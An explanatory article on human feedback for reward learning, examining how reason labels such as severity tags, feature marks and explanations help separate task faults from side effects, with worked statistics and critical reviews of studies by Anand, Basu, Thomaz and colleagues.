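# Human feedback that says why an action was disapproved

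## Why disapproval alone does not say what was wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior, instead of the programmer-written score that ordinary reinforcement learning uses. A person, the trainer, approves or disapproves of what the agent (a system that acts in steps) does, or picks the better of two attempts. A learning algorithm fits a reward model to many such judgments. The reward model scores new behavior roughly as the trainer would, and the agent learns to act in ways that raise its score. Developers use the method to tune language models, and researchers have tried forms of it on robots and game characters since the early 2000s.

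Each judgment usually carries very little information. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes the pairwise comparisons common in language-model training as "just a very limited way to provide feedback". A comparison, like a press on a thumbs-down button, records approval or disapproval but not the reason for it, though the trainer normally has one. A reason label is any record of that reason, such as a tag, a mark on the feature that mattered, or a sentence of explanation. Reason labels take extra effort, so whether they are worth collecting depends on how much more reliably they let a learning algorithm tell one kind of fault from another.

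The separation matters most for side effects, which are unwanted changes that an agent causes while doing its task and that its task reward does not count. For example, a household robot that carries tea might sometimes be slow and sometimes break a vase on the way. Its owner has only a "disapprove" button and presses it after a slow run, a run that breaks a vase, and a run with both faults, so all three look the same in the log.

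### The objective the robot should learn

The task reward is the part of the learned objective that scores how well the robot did its assigned job: the right cup, in the right room, soon enough. The side-effect penalty is the part that subtracts for damage along the way. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

objective = a·T − b·S

Here T is the task reward, S is the amount of side effects, and a and b are weights that represent how much the owner cares about each. Attribution means assigning a disapproval to the aspect of behavior that caused it. When feedback gives no reasons, the learning algorithm has to infer the attribution, and mistakes there cause errors in a and b.

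Small errors in the weights can change what the robot does. Suppose T is minus the number of seconds a delivery takes, S is the number of vases broken, and a is 1. The long way round takes 30 seconds. Squeezing past the hall table takes 20, with a one in ten chance of breaking the vase. The long way scores −30 and the short way scores −20 − 0.1b on average, so the robot squeezes past the table whenever b is below 100. If the owner would wait 300 seconds to save a vase, b should be 300. If the estimate is 80, the robot will keep breaking vases even though the learned objective penalizes breakage.

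### Why the two faults are hard to separate

Let L be how late the robot was on a given run and D how much damage it did. Both are features, that is, measurable properties of the behavior. A common assumption is that the chance of disapproval rises with both, in logistic form:

chance of disapproval = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + a·L + b·D))

where c sets how often the trainer disapproves of an average run. If lateness and damage come and go independently, the data contain slow runs with the vase intact and quick runs with the vase in pieces, and the verdicts on those runs pin down a and b separately. In a real house the two would probably go together. A cluttered hall slows the robot down and also pushes its path toward the table. Most of the bad runs are then bad in both ways, and a disapproval of such a run fits "too slow" about as well as it fits "broke the vase".

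When faults tend to occur together, a trainer needs more verdicts to estimate the weight of each one. *Detecting Multicollinearity Using Variance Inflation Factors*, a Penn State statistics lesson, gives the formula for linear regression: correlation among the predictors multiplies the variance of an estimated weight by 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of that predictor's variation that the other predictors account for. With only two predictors, R² is the square of their correlation r, so at r = 0.9 the factor is 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3. The trainer would then need about 5.3 times as many verdicts to estimate the weights as precisely as if the faults were uncorrelated.

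Suppose L and D are scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and the trainer's n verdicts carry noise with variance s². If r is the correlation between L and D, each estimated weight has variance s²/n × 1/(1 − r²), and the errors in the two weights have correlation −r. At r = 0.9, an estimate that puts too much weight on lateness will usually put too little on damage. The sum of the two weights, a + b, has variance 2s²/(n(1 + r)), which shrinks as r grows. But attribution depends on the difference, a − b, and its variance, 2s²/(n(1 − r)), grows without limit as r approaches 1.

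| Correlation r between lateness and damage | Growth in the variance of each weight, 1/(1 − r²) | Variance of a − b relative to variance of a + b, (1 + r)/(1 − r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 39 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 199 |

Moderate correlation between features does little harm. Penn State's rule of thumb is that a variance inflation factor above 4 deserves a closer look and one above 10 needs correction. The robot reaches those levels only at correlations of about 0.87 and 0.95. According to the same lesson, when an agent has more than two features, one can be close to a combination of several others even though every pairwise correlation is small. Checking pairwise correlations is therefore not enough to show that the weights are reliable.

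The formula is only approximate when verdicts are yes or no. Hsieh, Bloch and Larsen (1998), writing on sample sizes in medical statistics, use the same factor as an approximation for logistic regression, based on an earlier result for continuous, normally distributed predictors. Lateness might roughly fit that description, but whether a vase is broken has only two possible values, so 5.3 is best read as a rough estimate of the size of the problem.

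A developer could easily miss all this, because a reward model with badly estimated weights can still predict the trainer's verdicts well. Statistics By Jim quotes a standard regression textbook as saying that correlation among predictors does not in general prevent a good fit or spoil predictions of new observations. That holds for new observations that resemble the old ones. Suppose the true weights are a = 1 for lateness and b = 1 for damage, with enough verdicts to give each weight a standard error of 0.2 if the features were uncorrelated. At a correlation of r = 0.9, the standard error rises to 0.46, which makes estimates of 1.4 for lateness and 0.6 for damage plausible. These still add up to the correct total of 2, so the predictions remain accurate on ordinary runs, where lateness and damage rise together.

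A run that is one standard deviation quicker than average and two standard deviations more destructive should raise the trainer's disapproval by 1 (−1 for the speed, +2 for the damage), but the fitted weights lower the predicted disapproval by 0.2. Quick, destructive runs are rare in the training data, but an agent that optimizes the fitted objective will tend to find them because that objective rewards speed.

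### What a clean reason label changes

Suppose the owner's remote control has two buttons, "too slow" and "broke something", and the owner can press either, both or neither. The developer can then train a separate reward model for each category, one that predicts lateness complaints from L and one that predicts damage complaints from D. Each regression has only one predictor, so there is no other predictor for it to correlate with, and the inflation factor is 1 whatever the value of r.

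Separating the complaints produces this gain only if the features are separated too. Lateness and damage still tend to occur together in the runs, so the factor of 5.3 returns if a developer feeds both features into both models. Removing it requires using the knowledge that a damage complaint depends on damage alone. Many reward models work from raw video or text and can't be given D on its own. A clean label still helps these models, because a slow run with the vase intact gets no damage tag, which is evidence against lateness as the explanation of damage complaints.

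Clean labeling assumes that the owner never presses "broke something" out of irritation at the wait. That error is called leakage, a disapproval caused by one aspect but recorded under the label of another, and how often people make it should be measured rather than assumed. Clean labeling also requires the owner to report every fault. If the owner presses only the button for the worst fault, slow runs go unmarked as late whenever the vase breaks, and the lateness model learns to predict less disapproval of delay in those runs.

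Even with perfect category tags to separate the complaints, the developer would not know how many seconds of waiting are worth accepting to save a vase. To learn that, the developer still needs overall verdicts on runs that trade one fault against the other, or ratings of how bad each fault was.

A developer can get separate weights without reason labels by choosing which runs the trainer judges. Penn State's *Multicollinearity & Other Regression Pitfalls* recommends designed experiments, in which the researcher sets the predictors in advance, over observational data, in which the researcher does not control them. In the lesson's artificial data set with two uncorrelated predictors, the weight on each is the same whether or not the other is in the model. A developer with a simulator could show the trainer equal numbers of slow but careful runs and quick but clumsy ones. With a physical robot,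 the developer would have to break vases on purpose. The developer also has to know beforehand which side effects to vary, and often nobody has thought of them. Where staging runs is impractical, the developer can either ask for reasons or collect many more verdicts without them, depending on the resources each requires.

### Why a side-effect penalty is worth having on its own

The better argument for the split concerns what happens when the robot's job changes. The split may matter less for one robot that does one job in one house, as long as the robot ends up doing what its owner likes.

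*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the side-effect problem with a robot whose job is to move a box across a room. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for knocking it over, but a room can hold many other breakable things, and listing them all may not be feasible. An objective that covers only one aspect of the surroundings may in effect give no weight to the rest, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify a large disruption.

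"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes problems with two versions of a general penalty on change. Penalizing the distance between the room's present state and its starting state would lead the robot to resist every change, including changes that other people make. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the robot stood still works better, but standing still can be harmful, for instance when the robot is holding something heavy. Both versions also depend on how the designer represents the room. A spinning fan can be represented as a constant environment or as a constantly changing one.

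Amodei and colleagues propose learning the penalty instead, by training over many tasks with separate parameters for the side-effect and task parts of the objective. They reason that side effects may have more in common across tasks than goals do. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should avoid knocking over furniture. A developer could keep the learned penalty, discard the task part, and start the next robot with that penalty. They also suggest that a penalty shown to produce safe behavior on one task might be easier to certify on others. The idea is preliminary, and they did not test it in an experiment. They say the benefit applies where it makes sense to keep one component and drop the other, so a demolition robot would presumably need a different penalty.

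The proposal needs data about side effects in particular, and disapproval without a reason is a poor source of it. Suppose the tea robot's owner disapproves of slow runs, and slow runs mostly happen near the hall table. The algorithm then attributes part of the annoyance to being close to furniture. This does little harm while the robot carries tea, because lateness and closeness keep occurring together and the errors in their two weights offset each other. But a painting robot that inherits the penalty has to work right beside furniture for hours. The errors no longer offset each other, and the robot keeps away from the skirting boards. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the algorithm attributes some of the anger over broken vases to lateness, that part is discarded with the old task reward, and the new robot starts with too little caution.

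### What people put into a single signal

So far the trainer has been a formula with fixed weights, but real trainers are less consistent. In 2006, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* tested whether the rewards people give are compatible with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which treats a reward as an evaluation of what has just happened. In their computer game, 18 people trained Sophie, a simulated agent, to bake a cake. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page, players could not give Sophie commands. They could only send her a reward between −1 and 1, and all but one of them taught her the task.

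Many players used the reward as guidance as well as evaluation, to encourage something Sophie had not done yet. For example, 15 of the 18 players attached a reward to an empty bowl or baking tray on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with the object, so the player could only have meant "pick this up". On average, about 70 percent of players' rewards were positive, and most players favored praise even early on, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. The algorithm treated all these rewards as scores for the last action.

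The game also let players give something close to a reason label, by clicking on an object before sending a reward to show that the message was about that object. The experimenters recorded these clicks, but the learning algorithm ignored them. Many players tried the feature early on and then gave it up, and several explained afterwards that it had not seemed to do anything. People were apparently willing to say what their feedback was about, but they stopped when the extra effort had no visible result. Anyone who collects reasons and feeds them into training weeks later risks the same outcome.

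A later version of the game gave guidance its own mouse button. Players who had the button taught the task in 14.6 attempts on average, and their agents failed about 12 times, compared with 28.5 attempts and about 19 failures for players who had only the reward signal. This shows that splitting an overloaded signal into two can help ordinary users teach an agent through a simple interface. Guidance is not a reason for disapproval, though, so the result does not apply directly to feedback that gives reasons.

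Disapproval seems to be more ambiguous than approval. In *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* (2007), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argued that negative feedback is about both the past and what should happen next. "No" can mean that the action was a mistake, or that the present situation is bad and the agent should get out of it. They built the second meaning into their agent, Sophie, which responded to a clearly negative reward by reversing its last action if it could, for example by putting down what it had picked up. In a test with 97 web players, this change cut the average number of failed attempts from 6.9 to 4.4 without requiring any extra information from the players.

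In Sophie's kitchen, people gave feedback on both past and future actions. People in a 2025 study all evaluated past actions but still meant different things by their scores. For *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot as it played Set, a card game in which the player looks for a set of three cards among twelve. Each card has a number, a shape, a color and a fill, and three cards make a set if each of these properties is the same on all three cards or different on all three. The robot followed a script, so everyone saw the same wrong answers before the right one, and they scored each wrong answer from 1 to 10.

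A wrong answer in Set can be nearly right by containing one or two of the three correct cards, or by satisfying the matching rule on most of the four properties while using the wrong cards. The researchers fitted a regression for each person that used these two measures to predict their scores. Nine people gave significant weight only to the number of correct cards, seven only to the number of matching properties, and 20 to both. The regressions explained 84 percent of the variation in scores on average, so people scored consistently. In interviews, they described their scoring in much the same terms.

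Georgiou and colleagues tested whether the differences mattered by using each person's fitted habit to score millions of simulated boards, then training a separate neural network on each set of scores. On new boards, the networks gave the right answer 62.9 percent of the time on average, with individual networks ranging from 3.2 to 100 percent. Trainers who knew more about machine learning did not produce significantly better networks. Developers therefore cannot rely on consistent scores or expert trainers to produce a good learner.

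The researchers could recover each person's weights because the two kinds of near miss can vary independently in Set, and they scripted some boards so that one improved while the other stayed the same. A household robot's ordinary runs are not scripted this way. Both kinds of near miss are also task faults, and a game of Set has no side effects such as broken objects. The study shows that people weigh two task faults differently. It is plausible that they also mix task faults with side effects, but neither the card game nor Sophie's kitchen tested this.

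### Three ways to attach a reason

A category tag is a choice from a short fixed list, such as "too slow" or "broke something", and a severity tag is a grade, such as "mild" or "severe". Adding a tag takes the trainer one more click. The designer has to choose the right categories in advance, since a fault missing from the list will get the wrong tag or none.

With a feature mark, the trainer points to the measurable property their verdict was based on, such as the robot's distance from the hall table. The trainer has to understand what the features mean and know which one mattered. This is easy when the feature is distance, but harder for most of the features a neural network computes.

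A written explanation is a sentence or two in the trainer's own words, such as "You cut the corner and caught the vase with your elbow." It can describe a fault that nobody foresaw. But it takes longer than a click, and someone or something then has to turn it into a training signal. Metz and colleagues describe this tension for human feedback in general: people do better with an expressive channel, while a learning agent needs input that translates into an update of its model. A tag needs almost no translation, but it cannot include details such as how the vase was hit.

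## A robot that asks how severe the side effect was

A severity tag, which grades the damage as mild or severe, is about the smallest reason label a trainer can add. Adaptive feedback selection, a method from Oregon State University, uses these tags to teach a robot which side effects to avoid. The robot chooses where to ask for feedback and in what format, and some formats include a tag. Anand and Saisubramanian introduced the method in a 2024 workshop paper, *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, and revised it that December in a preprint, *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*. The journal version, by Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2026), has the preprint's title and adds a study in which 30 people trained a robot arm.

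This is probably the most direct test so far of whether reason labels help with side effects. But the most relevant comparison is in the workshop paper's appendix, and the study with people did not include it.

### Asking only about safety

The robot starts with a complete task reward. Anand and colleagues assume that its model of the world lacks only details unrelated to the job. In their running example, a robot arm carries a blue block to a white bin by the shortest path. A cardboard box and a glass bowl stand in the way, and the arm's model has no penalty for hitting them. The arm learns a side-effect penalty from human feedback, adds it to the task reward with fixed weights (both 1 in the simulations), and plans its route again.

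This setup removes much of the attribution problem before anyone adds a tag. The feedback can't distort the task reward, because the robot doesn't learn the task reward from it. In the study with the physical arm, a participant who gave approval feedback watched one simulated action and clicked "yes" or "no" to indicate whether it was safe. A single action can hardly be late, so the participant had little reason to answer "no" out of impatience. Asking only about safety therefore separates damage from delay, and answering takes the trainer no more effort than giving an ordinary verdict. The tag can then be used to grade the damage.

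The separation is less clear in some of the other formats. Anand and colleagues describe the six formats below. A "state" is the robot's situation at one moment, including its position and what is there.

| Format | What the trainer does | What the program records |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approves or disapproves of an action in a given state | Approved: no side effect. Disapproved: severe |
| Annotated approval | Does the same, and tags each disapproved action as mild or severe | The tag |
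| Corrections | Watches the robot follow its plan, and steps in with an acceptable action when the robot's is not | The trainer's action: no side effect. All other actions in that state: severe |
| Annotated corrections | Does the same, and tags the damage from the robot's action | The tag, for that action |
| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions | Picked: no side effect. Other: severe |
| Demonstration compared with the robot's own action | Shows a safe action | The robot's action, if it matches: no side effect. If it differs: severe |

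The program turns every answer into one of three labels, with penalties of 0 for no side effect, 5 for a mild one and 10 for a severe one. It records a bare "no" as severe, and uses the mild label only when a tag specifies it. According to the preprint, designers could use any number of categories, provided the feedback formats include the same ones.

Ranking and demonstration let task preferences back into the feedback. Suppose the arm asks a trainer to rank two safe moves over an empty stretch of table. Anand and colleagues assume that the trainer picks at random, but someone who knows where the bin is would probably pick the move toward it. The program then records the other move as a severe side effect, although its only fault is that it takes longer. A demonstration causes the same problem whenever the trainer and the robot prefer different safe routes. The narrow question was supposed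 to prevent this kind of leakage, which comes from the recording rule even if the trainer makes no mistake.

### How a missing tag changes the route

One of the simulated worlds is a grid of rooms with vases in it. Breaking a vase that stands on carpet is a mild side effect, and breaking one on a hard floor is severe. Each move carries a penalty of 1. A robot that has learned from approvals alone assigns the same penalty of 10 to breaking either kind of vase.

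Suppose the robot has three ways to its goal. (The routes are invented, the penalties are those of the experiments, and the arithmetic ignores the one move in five that fails.)

| Route | Moves | Total cost with tags | Total cost with bare verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a vase on hard floor | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| Over a vase on carpet | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| Around both vases | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With tags, the robot takes the carpet route, which has the lowest true cost. With bare verdicts, it drives over the vase on the hard floor, which is the worse accident. The label was meant to be cautious, but it taught the robot that breaking either vase is equally bad, so the robot has no reason to take three extra moves to cause the less serious accident.

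If a wall closes the hard-floor route, the untagged robot makes the opposite error. The tagged robot still crosses the carpet, at a cost of 16, but the untagged robot goes all the way around, taking nine extra moves to avoid damage that counts for only five.

When the choice is between the two vases, the untagged robot errs if the carpet route is up to five moves longer. When the choice is between the carpet vase and a clean detour, it errs if the detour adds between five and ten moves. Outside those ranges, both robots take the same route. For example, if the robot can get around every vase in two or three extra moves, the severity tag changes nothing, because a penalty of 5 already makes the detour worthwhile.

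Like category tags, severity tags don't show how many extra moves the robot should make to avoid breaking a vase. Here the designers set those numbers at 5 and 10, so a robot with perfect tags would break a vase to save 11 moves, even if its owner would gladly wait 300 moves to keep the vase intact.

### Choosing where to ask

A trainer will answer only a limited number of questions, so the robot tries to ask in states where its current predictions are wrong. It does this in three steps.

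The program first groups similar states using k-means clustering, a standard method that sorts items into a chosen number of groups. It measures how alike two states are by the features they share. In the vase world, the features are whether a vase is present and whether the floor has carpet. Anand and Saisubramanian list three valid combinations: no vase and no carpet, a vase without carpet, and a vase on carpet. They use three clusters, so each cluster can match one of the three severity grades.

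Second, the robot estimates how wrong it was in each cluster. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

It is zero when the distributions are the same and grows when p gives weight to outcomes that are unlikely under q. Here p is the distribution of "none", "mild" and "severe" among the labels for a state's actions, and q is the distribution of the same labels in the robot's predictions before the latest feedback.

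Anand and colleagues give an example with four possible actions in a state. The robot predicts that all four are harmless, so q is (1, 0, 0). The trainer then disapproves of one action without adding a tag, which makes p equal to (0.75, 0, 0.25). The divergence is infinite because q gives "severe" zero probability, so working code has to replace the zeros with a small number. With 0.01 for each, the divergence is about 0.60, compared with about 0.02 for a state where the robot had correctly predicted four harmless actions. The comparison uses the predictions from before retraining because retrained ones would already reflect the correction and hide the mistake.

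Comparing shares ignores which action got which label. If the trainer disapproves of a move to the left and the robot predicted damage from a move to the right, the shares are equal and the divergence is zero.

Third, the robot divides its next batch of questions among the clusters in proportion to their average divergence. It rounds down, asks at least one question in every cluster, and gives any remainder to the cluster with the largest weight. With ten questions and weights of 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10, the clusters get seven, two and one. Anand and colleagues call the chosen states critical states.

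After each answer, the robot trains a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on a label, to predict the severity of actions it hasn't asked about. In the vase world, the forest's only inputs are the same two features, vase and carpet. It can't attribute damage to the robot's position or to how long the run has taken, because neither is an input. For separate labels to help a damage model, the model needs information about which features affect damage, and here the designers supplied it in advance. In a real house, somebody would first have to work out which features make damage mild or severe.

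### Choosing the format

The robot uses one format for the whole batch. It picks the format f with the highest value of

ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √( log t / (n_f + ε) )

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person answers in format f, and C(f) is the effort the answer takes. The current round number is t, n_f is the number of answers so far in format f, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. V_f is the average KL divergence between the labels and the forest's predictions after training on feedback in format f.

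The journal text calls V_f the information gain of a format and says the robot maximizes it, but the formula divides by V_f, so a larger value makes the format less attractive. The preprint and the journal print the same formula, and the workshop paper explains it. There, Anand and Saisubramanian define information gain as the inverse of the divergence, so a low V_f means the feedback helped. The first term is therefore larger for formats that leave little disagreement between the labels and the retrained forest, take little effort and are likely to get an answer. If annotated corrections have a cost of 6 and an answer probability of 0.65, the term is about 1.08 when the remaining divergence is 0.1, and about 0.27 when it is 0.4.

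The second term is a bonus for formats the robot has rarely used. In round five, it adds about 1.27 to a format that has been answered once and 0.63 to one that has been answered four times. Without the bonus, one lucky result could lead the robot to choose the same format in every later round.

If the person answers, the robot updates its labels, retrains the forest and recalculates V_f. In the journal version, the budget shrinks by C(f) even if the person doesn't answer. The robot stops asking when the budget runs out or the divergence falls below a threshold.

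A low V_f means that the forest's predictions match the labels, but the labels may be wrong. For example, if a robot has received only bare approvals, every vase in its data is labeled "severe". The forest learns that rule easily and the divergence drops to zero, so the robot meets its condition for stopping while it is still wrong about every vase on carpet. Tagged answers would expose the error because they would conflict with the bare ones on carpet vases, but the formula has no term that favors formats that can express "mild".

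Choosing among formats only makes sense if people will give more than one kind of feedback. Anand and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein on attitudes toward side effects as evidence that users are generally willing to do so. Willingness stated in a survey is weaker evidence than answers given in front of a robot, and it does not show how much effort a tag takes.

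### What the tag added in simulation

The journal version tests the method in three simulated worlds, with a program in place of the trainer. One is the world with the vases. The second is a city where driving over grass is a mild side effect and driving over grass with puddles is a severe one. In the third, the robot pushes a box and can prevent damage by wrapping it first. Anand and colleagues compare their robot with several others, including one that ignores side effects, one that knows the true penalties, and one that uses an earlier method by Ghosal, Zurek, Brown and Dragan (2023), which chooses a feedback format according to how reliably the person seems to answer in it. Adaptive selection incurred side-effect penalties similar to or lower than those of the other learning methods.

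This made the robot worse at its task. In the city, its average cost to reach its goal was 64.8, compared with 36.1 for the robot that ignored side effects and 51.4 for the one that knew the true penalties. Anand and colleagues say the method does not substantially affect task performance, which is hard to reconcile with that result. A robot that treats all grass as severe damage would take detours that raise its cost, although other errors could also cause such detours.

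The workshop paper counts the accidents by severity. In a vase world where the robot can't avoid all damage, the robot trained with the Ghosal method broke an average of 0.8 vases on carpet and 5.1 on hard floor. The robot that knew the true penalties broke 2.0 on carpet and 1.1 on hard floor. Much like the untagged robot in the three-route example, the first robot mostly avoided the mild accidents and caused severe ones instead. Anand and Saisubramanian attribute this to a reward that doesn't fully capture the difference between mild and severe. The robot using adaptive selection averaged 0.7 on carpet and 1.3 on hard floor.

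None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the tag, because adaptive selection also chooses the states and mixes the formats. In the appendix of the workshop paper, Anand and Saisubramanian isolate that effect by training a severity predictor on each format alone and measuring how often the predictor gives the right label. They also list the effort and answer probability they assumed for each format.

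| Format | Assumed effort | Assumed chance of an answer | Accuracy, vases avoidable | Accuracy, vases unavoidable | Accuracy, box pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 9 | 0.50 | 73.9% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| Annotated approval | 7 | 0.60 | 73.9% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| Corrections | 8 | 0.70 | 83.0% | 76.6% | 70.5% |
| Annotated corrections | 6 | 0.65 | 100% | 96.3% | 92.3% |
| Demonstration | 5 | 0.60 | 70.8% | 65.3% | 61.6% |

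Adding the tag to corrections raised accuracy by 17 to 22 percentage points, but adding it to approval did not raise accuracy in any of the three worlds.

Annotating corrections improved the predictor only by helping it tell mild side effects from severe ones. The appendix gives an F1 score for each label, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if the predictor finds most cases of that label and raises few false alarms. For the label "no side effect", corrections scored 1.00, 0.97 and 0.94 in the three worlds, with or without annotations. The predictor trained without annotations was therefore about as good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, and in the first vase world it made no mistakes in doing so. But its F1 score for "mild" was zero because no mild label could enter the data, and its score for "severe" suffered because it put carpet vases in that class as well.

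In this test, a severity tag helped the robot rank side effects but not identify them. Ranking them is useful when some damage is unavoidable or avoiding it requires a long detour.

Annotated approval failed even though the simulated trainer supplied tags there too. Anand and Saisubramanian say that both kinds of approval need more samples, and the scores support this. In the box world, approval scored 61.6 percent both with and without tags, with an F1 of zero for both kinds of damage. A predictor that always answered "no side effect" would get the same scores. When seeking approval, the robot asks about randomly chosen actions in the critical states, so many of its questions probably concern harmless moves, and a tag adds nothing to a "yes". Corrections start from the robot's own plan, which runs into things, so the trainer has damage to grade almost every time.

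If that explanation is right, the value of a tag depends on how often the trainer has something to disapprove of. The preprint offers some support for this. Anand and Saisubramanian found that approval, with or without annotation, did considerably better when combined with corrections, while combining the two forms of approval still required many more samples.

The appendix also gives reason to doubt the rule for choosing formats. When Anand and Saisubramanian set all efforts and answer probabilities equal, the robot mostly chose approval or annotated approval. They take this as a sign that these formats are the most informative, since approval questions can cover any action, not just those in the robot's plan. But when used alone, these two formats led to far less accurate predictions of severity than annotated corrections did. A rule that rewards agreement between the labels and the forest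 would probably favor them anyway, because a forest can easily match data in which nearly every label is "no side effect".

The efforts assumed in these simulations make it impossible to tell how much extra work the tag requires. Annotated approval is approval plus one more judgment, so it can't plausibly take less work, yet its effort is set at 7, against 9 for bare approval. Annotated corrections are set at 6, against 8 for bare corrections. In the first term of the selection formula, these numbers and the assumed answer probabilities give annotated approval an advantage of about 54 percent over bare approval before the robot has learned anything, and annotated corrections an advantage of about 24 percent over bare corrections. A fair comparison would assign more effort to the annotated versions than to the bare ones, then test whether the tag was still worth including.

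### Thirty people and a robot arm

For the journal version, Anand and colleagues replaced the assumed efforts with people's own ratings. Thirty participants, aged 18 to 72, trained a Kinova arm to carry two objects, a soft orange toy and a hard white box, across a table with obstacles and put each in its own bin. The experimenters decided what counted as damage. Hitting something fragile, such as a glass vase, was mild if the arm was carrying the toy and severe if it was carrying the box. Hitting something sturdy with the box was mild.

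Each participant first practiced four feedback formats (approval, corrections, ranking and demonstration) and rated how much effort each took and how likely they would be to use it. They then trained the arm four times, each time with a different method of choosing the questions, and watched it carry out what it had learned.

| Method of choosing questions | Mean side-effect penalty (standard error) | Mean workload, 1 to 7 (standard error) |
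|---|---|---|
| Adaptive selection | 3.83 (1.21) | 2.34 (0.12) |
| Adaptive format, random states | 11.55 (1.57) | 2.26 (0.15) |
| Adaptive states, demonstrations only | 10.50 (0.37) | 2.56 (0.19) |
| Ghosal and colleagues' method | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.64 (0.19) |

Choosing the states well and mixing the formats both seem to matter a great deal, since the penalty was nearly three times as high without either one. The advantage over the earlier method is much less certain. The gap of 1.17 is smaller than the standard error of adaptive selection's mean, and Anand and colleagues report no significance test for the penalties. The earlier method had a standard error of zero, so every participant's robot received a penalty of exactly 5, the penalty for one mild accident. Adaptive selection did better on average but varied widely. If its standard error is taken across the 30 participants, the standard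 deviation is about 6.6, which is possible only if some participants' robots received penalties above 5.

This study did not measure the value of a severity tag, because neither annotated format was among the four tested. The task had mild and severe accidents, and the experimenters scored the arm on both, but participants had no way to report the difference. Under the recording rule, each "no" counted as severe. An arm that did well had learned where the damage was, which bare corrections had already been enough to teach in simulation.

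Participants rated their workload from 1 to 7 on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Approval, which meant clicking "yes" or "no", scored 2.11, and demonstration, which meant physically guiding the robot arm, scored 2.62. This difference of about half a point was the only statistically significant one between formats. A severity tag is one more click in the same dialog box, so it would probably add less than half a point, at least when the grade is obvious. Deciding whether a cracked vase counts as mild could take more thought than deciding that the arm shouldn't have hit it.

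The differences between methods of choosing questions were also small. The only significant difference was between random states (2.26) and the Ghosal method (2.64). Adaptive selection was not significantly less work than any alternative, although Anand and colleagues count the result as support for their hypothesis that it would reduce workload.

The method assumes that any feedback the robot receives is accurate. This was almost guaranteed in the simulations, because the artificial trainer demonstrated only safe actions. People sometimes choose the wrong tag, and Anand and colleagues acknowledge that biased feedback could teach the robot the wrong penalty.

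A small extension of the original experiment would test whether the tag's benefit justifies the effort. Participants could train the arm once with plain corrections and once with tagged ones, on a table where the arm must sometimes choose between two accidents. The workload questionnaire would measure how much effort tagging adds, and the number of severe accidents would show how much it helps.

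## Asking which features decided a judgment

Even with a severity tag, the robot has to work out which feature the trainer objected to, but the trainer could name it. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, tested this on driving style. A person watches two simulated drives along the same road, picks the better one, and says which feature was most responsible for the preference. The person chooses from seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and how well the car keeps to the center of its lane.

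The program holds a set of possible weights for the features, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities after every answer. It assumes that the person names feature f with probability

P(f) = e^(β·|w_f·Δ_f|) / Σ e^(β·|w_i·Δ_i|)

Here w_f is the feature's weight, Δ_f is how much the two drives differ on it, and the sum runs over all the features. β measures how reliably the person picks the feature that contributed most, and when β is 0 the choice is random. (The printed definition puts only Δ inside the absolute value, which would make people least likely to name a heavily penalized feature. The formula that Basu and colleagues use to fit β puts the weight inside too, as here.) When a person names a feature, the formula makes it likely that each of the others contributed less, but doesn't treat them as irrelevant.

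Suppose the tea robot's owner compares a run that is ten seconds late and breaks a vase with a run that has neither fault. Everyone would choose the second run, so the choice reveals almost nothing about a, the penalty for each second of delay, or b, the penalty for a broken vase. If the owner then says the broken vase decided it, the program can infer that b is probably larger than 10a. When slow runs also tend to break things, one run is worse on both counts in most pairs, and nearly all the information comes from the owner's stated reason.

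With two features, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + e^(−β(b − 10a))). The usual model of comparisons gives the same expression for a different pair, in which a quick run breaks the vase and a careful run arrives ten seconds later. Naming the vase therefore gives the program as much information as one comparison of those two runs, and it has the same limits. An owner who would wait 300 seconds to save the vase will name it at any shorter delay, so the program needs pairs with long delays to get close to the true b.

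In simulations with 20 sets of true weights, the feature question brought the learned weights closer to the true ones for the same number of queries, even when the simulated users made mistakes. Basu and colleagues then had ten students answer 20 queries with the feature question and 20 without. In ten new road situations, the students preferred the drive learned with the feature question 74 percent of the time.

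Adding the feature question requires twice as many answers, so 20 queries take 40 answers. Basu and colleagues did not account for this extra effort by testing 40 plain comparisons, nor did they report how long each kind of query took. The students rated the question as useful (5.8 out of 7 on average) and said they would answer it despite the extra work.

The pairs shown with the feature question were also different. In a pilot, people compared drives much more accurately when they were also asked the feature question. The fitted β for comparisons was 5.65 with the question and 1.6 without it. For two drives whose scores differ by 0.5, this means people would choose the better one about 94 percent of the time instead of 69 percent. Basu and colleagues suggest that their selection rule may explain this, because it favored pairs that differ in very few features, which are easier to compare.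 They never showed those pairs without the feature question, so some of the 74 percent may be due to better pairs.

Letting people answer "I don't know" helped in simulation. In one case, it raised the probability that the program gave to the true weights after 40 queries from 0.012 to 0.016. When the rule for selecting queries also accounted for the chance of an "I don't know", the probability fell to 0.003. Basu and colleagues had expected this better model of the user to help, and they suspect that their measure of a query's value works badly with it.

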